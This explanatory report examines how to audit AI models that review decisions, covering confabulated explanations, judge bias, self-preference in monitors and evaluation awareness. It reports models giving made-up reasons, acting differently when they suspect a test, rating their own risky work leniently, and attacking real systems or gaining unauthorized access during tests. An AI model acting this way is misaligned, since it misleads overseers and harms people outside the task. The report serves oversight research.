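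The models also made up reasons for the planted word. When Opus 4.1 accepted "bread" as intentional, it said the sentence had brought bread to mind and did not mention the real cause, Lindsey's intervention. A single answer can therefore contain both a claim that depends on what happened inside the model ("I meant to say it") and an invented reason for it. An auditor who confirms one part of an explanation should not assume that the rest is true.

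The effect is too unreliable for an auditor to depend on. It was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both from 2025, and weaker or absent in the other Claude models. It also appeared only when Lindsey changed certain layers of the network. In a separate experiment, Opus 4.1 detected and named a concept added to its activations only about 20% of the time, even with the best settings, and Lindsey describes failure as the norm.

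G. and Lindsey found a similar effect in Llama 3.1 70B. They gave it prompts such as "Think of a food", sometimes wrote the beginning of the answer themselves, and then asked the model whether someone had done so. They then replaced the model's stored activations for the prompt with those for a more specific one, such as a request to describe haggis. When the model had freely written about some other food, this replacement could make it report that someone else had started its answer. This worked in all eight topics they tried. The replacement also worked in reverse. When they had planted an opening about haggis, switching to the activations for the haggis request made the model less likely to report that the opening was planted. The probability of such a report fell from between 56% and 99% to below 1% in four of five topics, and to 16% in the other.

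The replacement worked even after the model had finished its answer, so the model seems to make the comparison only when asked. G. and Lindsey believe that the model compares its answer with a stored intention. But replacing the activations for the whole question also changes how the model represents the question. An answer about pizza looks out of place after a request to describe haggis, whether or not the model intended anything. Lindsey's single-word experiment is less open to this objection, because it left the sentence in place and checked whether the model could still copy it out.

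How a model is asked about its internal states can affect its answer as much as its ability to detect them. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added concepts to the activations of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and asked whether it had noticed. It said yes in 0.3% of cases. After it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the figure rose to 39.9%, while false alarms increased by only 0.6 percentage points. A model's denial may therefore reflect what it has learned to say about itself rather than what it can detect.

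### Innocent explanations for planted errors

Models also invent explanations when nobody asks for one. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) had 19 open-weight models answer simple factual questions. Each time a model wrote "the", the software replaced it with an unrelated word, and the model had to continue from there. In fewer than 0.1% of replies, the model stated that a word had been replaced, though some models remarked in almost half of their replies that a word was out of place.

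The models that commented on the odd word usually blamed a typo, a joke or the user. Qwen 2.5 72B had not written the word "Rowboat" that appeared in its reply after a correct answer about the days of the week, but it apologized and said it had meant to write "That's all!"

Explaining the odd word as a typo looks like rationalization, but it is also a sensible guess for a model with no reason to suspect tampering. The software also kept replacing "the" in the explanations, which made them harder to write. Most replies became incoherent or kept returning to the odd word.

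Cetoli also measured how hard it was for each model to predict the text just after a substitution. The text became harder to predict for all 19 models, which Cetoli takes as a sign that they registered the interference internally without reporting it. But a stray "rowboat" would make any text harder to predict, whoever wrote it, so this result doesn't show that the models recognized the word as not their own.

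### When there was no choice to report

An explanation can also be false because the model had not yet made the decision it describes. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) showed this with a guessing game. The experimenter gave Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options, told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE", and later asked which option they had chosen.

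The models' answers could not have been reports of a secret choice. Every run of the game had exactly the same text up to the question, and a model's internal state depends only on that text. If one run ended with "3" and another with "7", the difference must have arisen when the software randomly picked the final answer. The answers were spread over all ten options.

When the instructions stated the secret choice in advance, the models assigned it a probability of about 99.9%. Shkolnikov also let the software draw an option as the models' own choice and added it to the conversation. The models then kept to it about 99% of the time, and their explanations matched whichever option had been drawn. If the instructions also gave a reason for the choice, the models repeated that reason.

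If a model gives a borderline application an 80% probability of "approve" and a 20% probability of "reject", random sampling will sometimes select "reject". When asked why, the model can point to weaknesses in the application, and these may explain why the probability of rejection was 20% and not zero. They can't explain why this run ended in rejection when most others did not, because that was chance.

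Shkolnikov's result is compatible with models settling on some things in advance. G. and Lindsey had Llama 3.1 70B answer eight open-ended requests 50 times each, and it returned to the same topic much more often than the version not trained as an assistant. A strong leaning of this kind exists before the model writes its first word and is the same in every run. If a model would approve a case 99 times out of 100, its explanation could in principle describe that leaning accurately.

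A model can still have a basis for such an explanation in a fresh context. Its activations at each point depend only on the text so far, so giving it the same instructions and case again recreates almost the same activations. It can't recover the outcome of the random sampling or any reasoning the script did not save. An auditor who wants the best explanation should therefore repeat the original instructions and case exactly, then add the verdict. Summarizing the case or changing the instructions would make the model explain a decision it reached under different conditions.

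Having a model write its reasons before its verdict helps because the model then reads them as it decides, whereas reasons written afterwards cannot have influenced the verdict. But even reasons written first can leave out something important.

### Reasons that leave out the cause

Researchers can test for such omissions by adding an irrelevant cue to the prompt. If the cue changes the verdict and the stated reasons don't mention it, the reasons are incomplete. Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani did this in *The Silent Judge* with LLM judges that compared pairs of answers to questions and pairs of creative texts. The judges relied on the added cues but did not acknowledge them.

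The cue can also be a warning about the verdict's consequences. In *Context Over Content*, three judges scored the same 1,520 responses while the researchers varied one sentence about what the scores would mean for the model that wrote them. The judges were more lenient when told that low scores would harm that model's prospects. The responses had not changed, so an explanation that mentions only their quality would leave out the reason for the higher scores.

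*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) examines the explanations more closely. Five small open-weight judges, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, compared two summaries of the same document. In most of the experiments, one model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other. The researchers labeled one summary as the work of a language model and the other as that of an older summarizing program, then swapped or removed the labels.

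The clearest evidence of rationalization comes from the version without labels. Two people who checked 100 of the pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. Judges that had to give a verdict immediately could declare a tie but never did in 1,000 comparisons. Each time, they picked a winner and explained in a few sentences why it was better, so most of their explanations must have been for a difference that barely existed.

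When the judges had to write notes quoting the texts and then judge from those notes alone, they declared a tie in 82% to 94% of comparisons. This suggests that collecting evidence before the verdict leaves less room for invented reasons. It could also have made the judges reluctant to pick a winner even when one summary was better, but comparing nearly identical summaries can't test for that.

The researchers first showed the judges false labels and then revealed the true ones. Judges that had given an immediate verdict changed it in 76% to 85% of cases, compared with 5% to 22% for those that had collected evidence first. The higher rates are hard to interpret. The labels' content can't explain why Mistral and Zephyr, another of the five, reversed most of their verdicts after the reveal, because both picked the same summary in all 1,000 comparisons with true labels and in all 1,000 with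 false ones. The judges may have taken the second question as a hint that they had been wrong, but the researchers didn't test this by asking twice with the same labels.

The paper also reports that even when the verdict stayed the same, the explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the paper's formula, two unrelated texts would score about 0.5, so these values are too high for two comments on the same summaries. They may be the share of explanations that changed by more than some set amount. A reworded explanation is not necessarily a rationalization, and a shift toward whatever the label suggests would be a better sign of one. Even for Mistral, the most affected judge, only about 43% of explanations were closer to the favored label than to the other one, which is no more than chance could produce.

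The label comparison in the full audit is the same kind of test. In the invented example, the model answered differently under the two labels for 72 of its own verdicts, and nothing else about the reviews had changed. If the reasons in those 72 pairs discuss only the merits of the application, many of them leave out the label's effect on the answer. The auditor can't tell which ones, because ordinary variation between runs would also have changed some of the answers.

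### Switching verdicts in an audit

An auditor can add the switched verdict to the test with one more set of reviews. The model sees each case with the opposite of its actual verdict, again under both labels, and says whether the verdict is right and why. The original reasons have to be left out everywhere, since they would contradict a switched verdict. Suppose the uphold rates for the actual verdicts stay the same without them:

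| Share upheld | "Other" label | "Own" label |
|---|---|---|
| The actual verdict | 80% | 92% |
| The opposite verdict | 25% | 40% |
| Sum | 105% | 132% |

Adding the share of actual verdicts the model upholds to the share of opposite verdicts it upholds distinguishes a change of mind from a tendency to agree with whatever it is shown. If the model decided each case again and upheld only the verdicts that matched, it would uphold 84% of the actual verdicts and 16% of the opposite ones, which add up to 100%. A less stable model might uphold 70% and 30%, which also add up to 100%. A sum above 100% means the model tends to agree with the verdict it is shown.

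Under the "own" label, the sum is 132%, so the model must have upheld both "approve" and "reject" for at least 32% of the cases, or 128 applications. Under the "other" label, the minimum is 5%, or 20 applications. Deference to the user could account for some of the agreement under either label, but the additional 27 points appear only when the verdict is labeled as the model's own. Similarly, in experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma stuck to a visible answer only when the answer was presented as its own.

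The cases where the model upheld both verdicts are the best place to look for rationalization. A person or another model can list the facts each explanation relies on, without seeing the label. If the model cites a steady income for approval and a short credit history for rejection, it may just be describing two sides of a close case. If it cites the same two-year gap in employment as a sign of resilience in one explanation and of unreliability in the other, the gap probably had little influence on the verdict.

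The auditor can also test a stated reason by changing the fact it relies on. Suppose the model's stated reason for rejecting an application is a gap in employment, and it rejects that application in nine out of ten re-decisions. The auditor removes the gap, changes nothing else, and runs ten more re-decisions. If the model now rejects the application only twice, the gap mattered. If it still rejects the application nine times, either the gap made no difference or the application had other weaknesses that were enough on their own. The auditor could find out which by removing those weaknesses as well, one at a time and then together.

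## Whether re-review audits strengthen oversight

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. Models already do much of this work. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one advanced model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. A re-review audit tests whether the reviewing model's judgments are consistent.

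*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind that article, found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. Auditing the reviewer can't reverse that, because even a perfect reviewer can judge only what is in the record. But an audit can help people decide how far to trust the reviewer's verdicts.

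The case for these audits assumes that reversed verdicts are wrong more often than confirmed ones, that the auditor needs no answer key, that the tests require few resources, and that a difference between a model's verdicts on decisions labeled "own" and "other" reveals leniency.

### Reversed verdicts and errors

In the invented example of 400 applications, the model's second decision differed from its first in 64 cases. Suppose that 60 of the original verdicts were wrong, and that the re-decision reversed 30 of those and 34 of the 340 right ones:

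| Original verdict | Reversed | Confirmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Right | 34 | 306 | 340 |
| Share wrong | 47% | 9% | 15% |

A person who checked the 64 reversed verdicts would find 30 errors, compared with about 10 in 64 verdicts picked at random, so reversals are a good place to look. But the model also confirmed 30 errors, which a person checking only the reversals would miss.

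Replacing the first verdicts with the second ones would not help. When the only options are approve and reject, every reversal either corrects an error or creates one. The second set would contain 64 errors, of which 30 are repeated and 34 are new.

That result doesn't depend on the numbers chosen here. Two runs of the same model with the same instructions have the same expected error rate, so over many cases about half of the reversals should correct errors in the first set and the other half should introduce new ones, however accurate the model is. Only the share of first-set errors that the second run reverses will vary.

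That share can be very small if the errors are systematic. Suppose the model would repeat 50 of its 60 wrong verdicts every time, and the other 10 came from 20 cases on which it chooses at random. A re-decision would reverse about 5 wrong verdicts and 5 right ones, and confirm 55 wrong ones. The confirmed verdicts would be wrong 14% of the time, barely below the 15% for the whole set. Yet the match rate would rise from 84% to 97.5%, so an auditor without an answer key might think this model was the better judge.

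The models made many errors of this kind on Ding's science questions. On 28% of the questions that students gave to GPT-4.1, the model settled on a wrong answer in at least 80% of its attempts for every student who tried the question. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini did so on 14% of its questions and was slightly more accurate overall. Only two or three students tried a typical question, so a few of these errors might have disappeared with more attempts.

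### Working without an answer key

Many decisions that people want to audit have no answer key. Re-review can still reveal errors in them, because if a model reverses its decision, one of the two verdicts was wrong. But the audit can't show which verdict was wrong, or how many errors the model made both times.

Having a person check a sample of the verdicts can fill part of this gap. If they checked 64 of the 336 confirmed verdicts in the first version of the example, they would find about 6 errors, which scales up to about 30 in the whole group. Because the sample is small, the true number could be anywhere from about 15 to 60. The person may also be wrong, as the pathologists' inconsistent readings show. Re-decision reduces how much human judgment an audit needs, but a person still has to judge some of the cases.

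Following up on the results of a re-review audit takes the most effort, because people have to do it and a large review can produce far more reversals than they could check. The full test on 400 cases takes only 2,400 model runs: 400 re-decisions, 400 verdicts from a second model, and 1,600 re-reviews.

Re-reviewing the decisions from a large search could create a lot of checking for people. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search to learn how often Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar severity. If a second, blind review changed just 1% of Claude's verdicts, people would have 92,000 transcripts to check.

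An auditor could instead re-review a random sample of 10,000 and estimate a 1% reversal rate to within about 0.2 percentage points. But the sample would almost certainly include none of the four incidents, so the auditor would learn little about whether Claude recognizes a serious one. To test that, the auditor would have to add known incidents and see whether Claude flags them each time.

### What the gap between labels can show

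The strongest argument for a re-review audit is that it can reveal leniency that re-decision can't. A gap between the labels shows leniency without an answer key, provided the gap is larger than the ordinary variation between runs.

Finding no gap is much weaker evidence. In the study by Khullar and colleagues, where the work appeared mattered far more than who was named as its author, so a model could pass a test that used only author labels and still be lenient when it reviews its work in the conversation that produced it.

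This limits what Anthropic's published test of self-preference can show. The test appears in the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of that part of the card, the test measured whether Claude models rate transcripts more favorably when told that Claude wrote them. The bias was below 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favoritism, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell in between.

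The improvement over Haiku is encouraging, but the test relied on telling the model who the author was. An average can also hide rare, large changes. A shift of 0.2 points could mean that every rating rose by 0.2, or that one in 50 rose by 10. The second pattern would be far more dangerous in a monitor, and Khullar and colleagues saw risk ratings drop from 9 or 10 to 0. Developers who run this test should publish the largest changes as well as the average.

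An audit should use verdicts that the model itself has recently given. Khullar and colleagues warn that developers often test monitors on a fixed set of examples written by people or other models, and these examples produce little of the bias. A monitor can then look more reliable than it will be when it reviews its own work, and its developer may set the threshold for blocking an action too high.

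### Other ways to get a second opinion

An auditor could spend the same effort on a different reviewer. In this invented comparison, the original model always makes 60 errors in 400 decisions, and the reviewer decides every case without seeing the first verdict, except in the last row:

| Reviewer | Errors found | Right verdicts flagged | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 30 | 34 | 30 |
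| The same model, when most errors are systematic | 5 | 5 | 55 |
| Another model with 60 errors, unrelated to the first model's | 51 | 51 | 9 |
| Another model with 60 errors, 30 of them shared | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Another model with 30 errors, 15 of them shared | 45 | 15 | 15 |
| A person who checks 64 random cases | About 10 | 0 | About 50 |

When an equally accurate model from another family disagrees with the original, it is no more likely than the original to be right. But it may make different mistakes, so its disagreements can expose more of the original's errors. If it shares half of those errors, it exposes no more of them than the first re-decision did. A more accurate reviewer also raises fewer false alarms. If it makes only 30 errors, three-quarters of its flags are real errors, compared with about half for a reviewer only as accurate as the original.

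The evidence on shared errors is limited but not reassuring. In Ding's comparison, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got the same 14 questions wrong. They gave different answers to only four of them, so comparing their answers would have revealed an error in only those four. If the choice had been between approve and reject, it would have revealed none, because two wrong verdicts would always match. Ding also found more overlap than chance would produce between GPT-4.1's errors and those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but treats the comparison as exploratory.

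Sending doubtful cases to a larger model is a common variation. It helps only if the larger model is better at those cases, and in Ding's study GPT-4.1 was no more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini. A system that chose between models based on how consistently they answered had no advantage over always using GPT-4.1 mini.

Another option is repeated sampling, in which the auditor runs the same model many times on each case and takes the most common verdict. Whether this helps depends on why the verdicts vary. Suppose a model is always wrong on 14 of the 400 cases and wrong 30% of the time on 152 others. It will make about 60 errors in one run and change about 64 verdicts in the next. A majority vote of 11 runs would reduce the errors to about 26.

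Now suppose the model chooses at random on 128 cases and is always right on the rest. It would also make about 64 errors and change about 64 verdicts in the next run, but voting would not remove any errors on average. An auditor needs repeated runs to tell these two models apart.

Changing how a model decides can help when repeating the question doesn't. Among the answers GPT-4.1 mini gave to Ding's questions at least 80% of the time, 39% were wrong when it answered directly, compared with 28% when it reasoned step by step first.

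Human spot checks are slow and find few errors when errors are rare. But people can catch mistakes that all the models share, and random sampling is the only method in the table that can estimate the total number of errors. The methods work best together, with re-decision or a second model flagging doubtful cases and people checking those along with a random sample of the rest.

### Consulting a copy that knows less

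Blind re-decision can also improve decisions directly. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave a model access to a fresh copy of itself that had not seen information likely to bias it. The hidden information was about the people in a case, not who had made an earlier decision.

GPT-4.1 and the small Qwen2.5-7B first made yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion. Each of the 65 scenarios had eight versions, which combined two genders with four races, plus a blinded version with neither. The answers were measured in log odds of "yes" against "no", where 0 is an even chance and each additional point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

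Adding race and gender shifted GPT-4.1's answer by an average of 3.85 points, regardless of direction. Starting from an even chance, a shift of that size toward "yes" would make "yes" 98% likely, but it might not change the verdict if the model was already nearly certain. Part of the shift may come from wording, because the blinded versions also used "they" instead of "he" or "she".

The researchers then tried to remove the effect with instructions. The table shows the average distance from the blinded answer, so lower is better:

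| Instruction to the model | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Do not discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Decide as if you did not know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| Judge only a redacted version, after seeing the original | 7.25 | 3.81 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from what the model would have said without the information. Some instructions reduced the average advantage of particular groups, so a test of group averages alone could have missed the damage to individual decisions. The models could not reliably predict what they would have decided without the information.

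Giving the models the blinded copy's actual answer worked much better. Both models usually followed it, their answers moved closer to the blinded ones than with no instruction at all, and they no longer significantly favored any group. But this depends on someone removing the right details. When the models could write the request to the copy themselves, GPT-4.1 did so in only 24% to 35% of cases when told to ignore race and gender or to imagine not knowing them. Its requests never explicitly stated race or gender, but pronouns revealed the person's gender in 18% to 33% of them, compared with 65% to 78% of Qwen's.

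A second experiment tested sycophancy, here the tendency to side with the user. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about cleaning, and showed the models both sides' accounts. They varied only the order of the accounts and which side was labeled as the user's. On average, GPT-4.1 favored a position by 9.34 more points when it belonged to the user. Telling the model not to be sycophantic turned it against the user instead, by 5.94 points.

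When given the verdict of a copy that didn't know which side was the user's, GPT-4.1 followed it 79% of the time and Qwen 85%. GPT-4.1 did so more often when the copy sided with the user (83%) than when it didn't (76%). So did Qwen (94% and 89%), although those two rates can't average to its overall rate of 85%.

Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, since they sided with the user over a copy's unbiased verdict. But this could also happen without knowing sycophancy, because the model that makes the final decision can still see which side is the user's, and the original bias may outweigh the copy's answer in some cases. A developer could avoid the problem by using the copy's verdict as the final decision.

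The exchange leaves a record of what the copy was told, what it answered, and whether the model followed that answer, so an auditor can review the decision even when the model overrules its copy. The method takes extra time and computation, and it can remove a bias only if someone thinks to hide the information that causes it. The copy has the same weights, so it will repeat any error that comes from the model's beliefs. Christian and Mazor acknowledge that hiding a relevant fact can also make a decision worse.

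Developers could also hide authorship by having a coding agent send its finished patch to a fresh copy of itself, which would decide whether to approve the patch without being told who wrote it. In Khullar's tests, models were best at telling working patches from faulty ones in this format.

### When a passed audit misleads

A developer could improve a model's audit results without improving its judgment. The simplest way is to train the model to repeat itself. If the training rewards agreement between runs rather than correct answers, the model can learn to give the same wrong verdict every time, and re-review will then find fewer errors.

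Ordinary training may have a similar effect. Ding suggests that training on human feedback may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more accurate. This would explain why GPT-4.1 was more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini but no more accurate, though Ding did not test this explanation.

One safeguard is to keep audit scores out of training. Anthropic took a similar approach when it monitored Mythos Preview's activations for signs of misbehavior. It sometimes fixed training problems that the monitoring revealed, but never used the activations directly as a training signal. An auditor should also include some cases with known answers to detect whether consistency rises without a rise in accuracy.

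A model may also behave differently because it suspects a test. In 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its thoughts. A model that considers the possibility doesn't necessarily believe it or act on it, so these observations don't show how much the results changed.

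cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes this criticism of the Mythos 5.2 system card. Anthropic reported that in 43% of audit transcripts, the model's internal activity suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped one of its choices. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. But cheema found little or no estimate of how the behavior changed, or in which direction.

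In one small experiment, a model behaved differently when told it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behavior. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days and covered one very obvious trap, and peralice calls the work tentative.

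Nobody appears to have measured how suspecting a test affects a model's judgments in a re-review audit, but the format could easily make a model suspicious. Ordinary users rarely ask a model to judge a verdict and tell it which AI system reached that verdict. If suspicion makes the model equally strict under both labels, the uphold rates will be too low, but the gap between them may remain. If the words "you wrote this" trigger the suspicion, the model may be especially strict with its own verdicts, and the gap will shrink or reverse.

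Reading the model's reasoning is not enough to tell whether it suspects a test. *Section 4b* reports that Mythos Preview mentioned being tested in 1.1% of audit turns, while its activations alone suggested awareness in another 6.5%. The auditor can test the effect of this awareness directly by telling the model in half of the runs that it is being evaluated. If the label gap differs between the two halves, it depends on what the model believes about the situation. The auditor still won't know what the model believed in the other half, so they should also hide some repeated cases in routine work, as researchers did with the handwriting examiners.

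A model can correctly judge that an action is wrong and still take it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during a security test. In simulated repeats, the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. A re-review audit measures how a model judges a verdict, so good results are only weak evidence of how the same model will behave when pursuing a task of its own.

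### Who could run the audits

A company that uses a model through an API can run most of the test itself. It needs its own logs and access to the same version of the model, but not the model's weights. Model developers can also compare versions before release, inspect activations, and draw cases from internal use.

Developers also have an interest in good results, and they increasingly rely on their own models for evaluation work. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex helped debug the systems used to evaluate them. A flaw in the model could then affect the audit as well as the verdicts. An outside evaluator with its own scripts would reduce this risk.

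A re-review audit requires the original cases and verdicts, which outside evaluators don't always get. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed an August report for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR expects different terms in future. An evaluator with only a developer's report could check its arguments but could not run a re-review audit.

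For each verdict, the auditor needs the exact text the model saw, including the developer's instructions and the order of the options. The auditor should also have the model version, the sampling settings, the model's stated reasons, and any reasoning the system saved. Later outcomes help establish which verdicts were right.

Incomplete records can produce false alarms. For the Mythos Preview system card, Claude Sonnet 4.6 screened 1,000 test transcripts for signs that Mythos Preview had deliberately underperformed, and people examined the 20 it flagged. Anthropic believes one flag arose because Sonnet 4.6 was confused by seeing only part of a long transcript. A blind repeat of the screening would show how many of the 20 flags and 980 passes depended on chance.

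Missing records are a more serious problem. Before searching 481 million transcripts, Anthropic had searched about 141,000 and found three of the four security incidents. While assembling transcripts to share with METR, it discovered that this earlier search had left out a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and it found the fourth incident there. Re-reviewing the verdicts from the earlier search could not have revealed this incident, because Claude had never given a verdict on the omitted transcripts.
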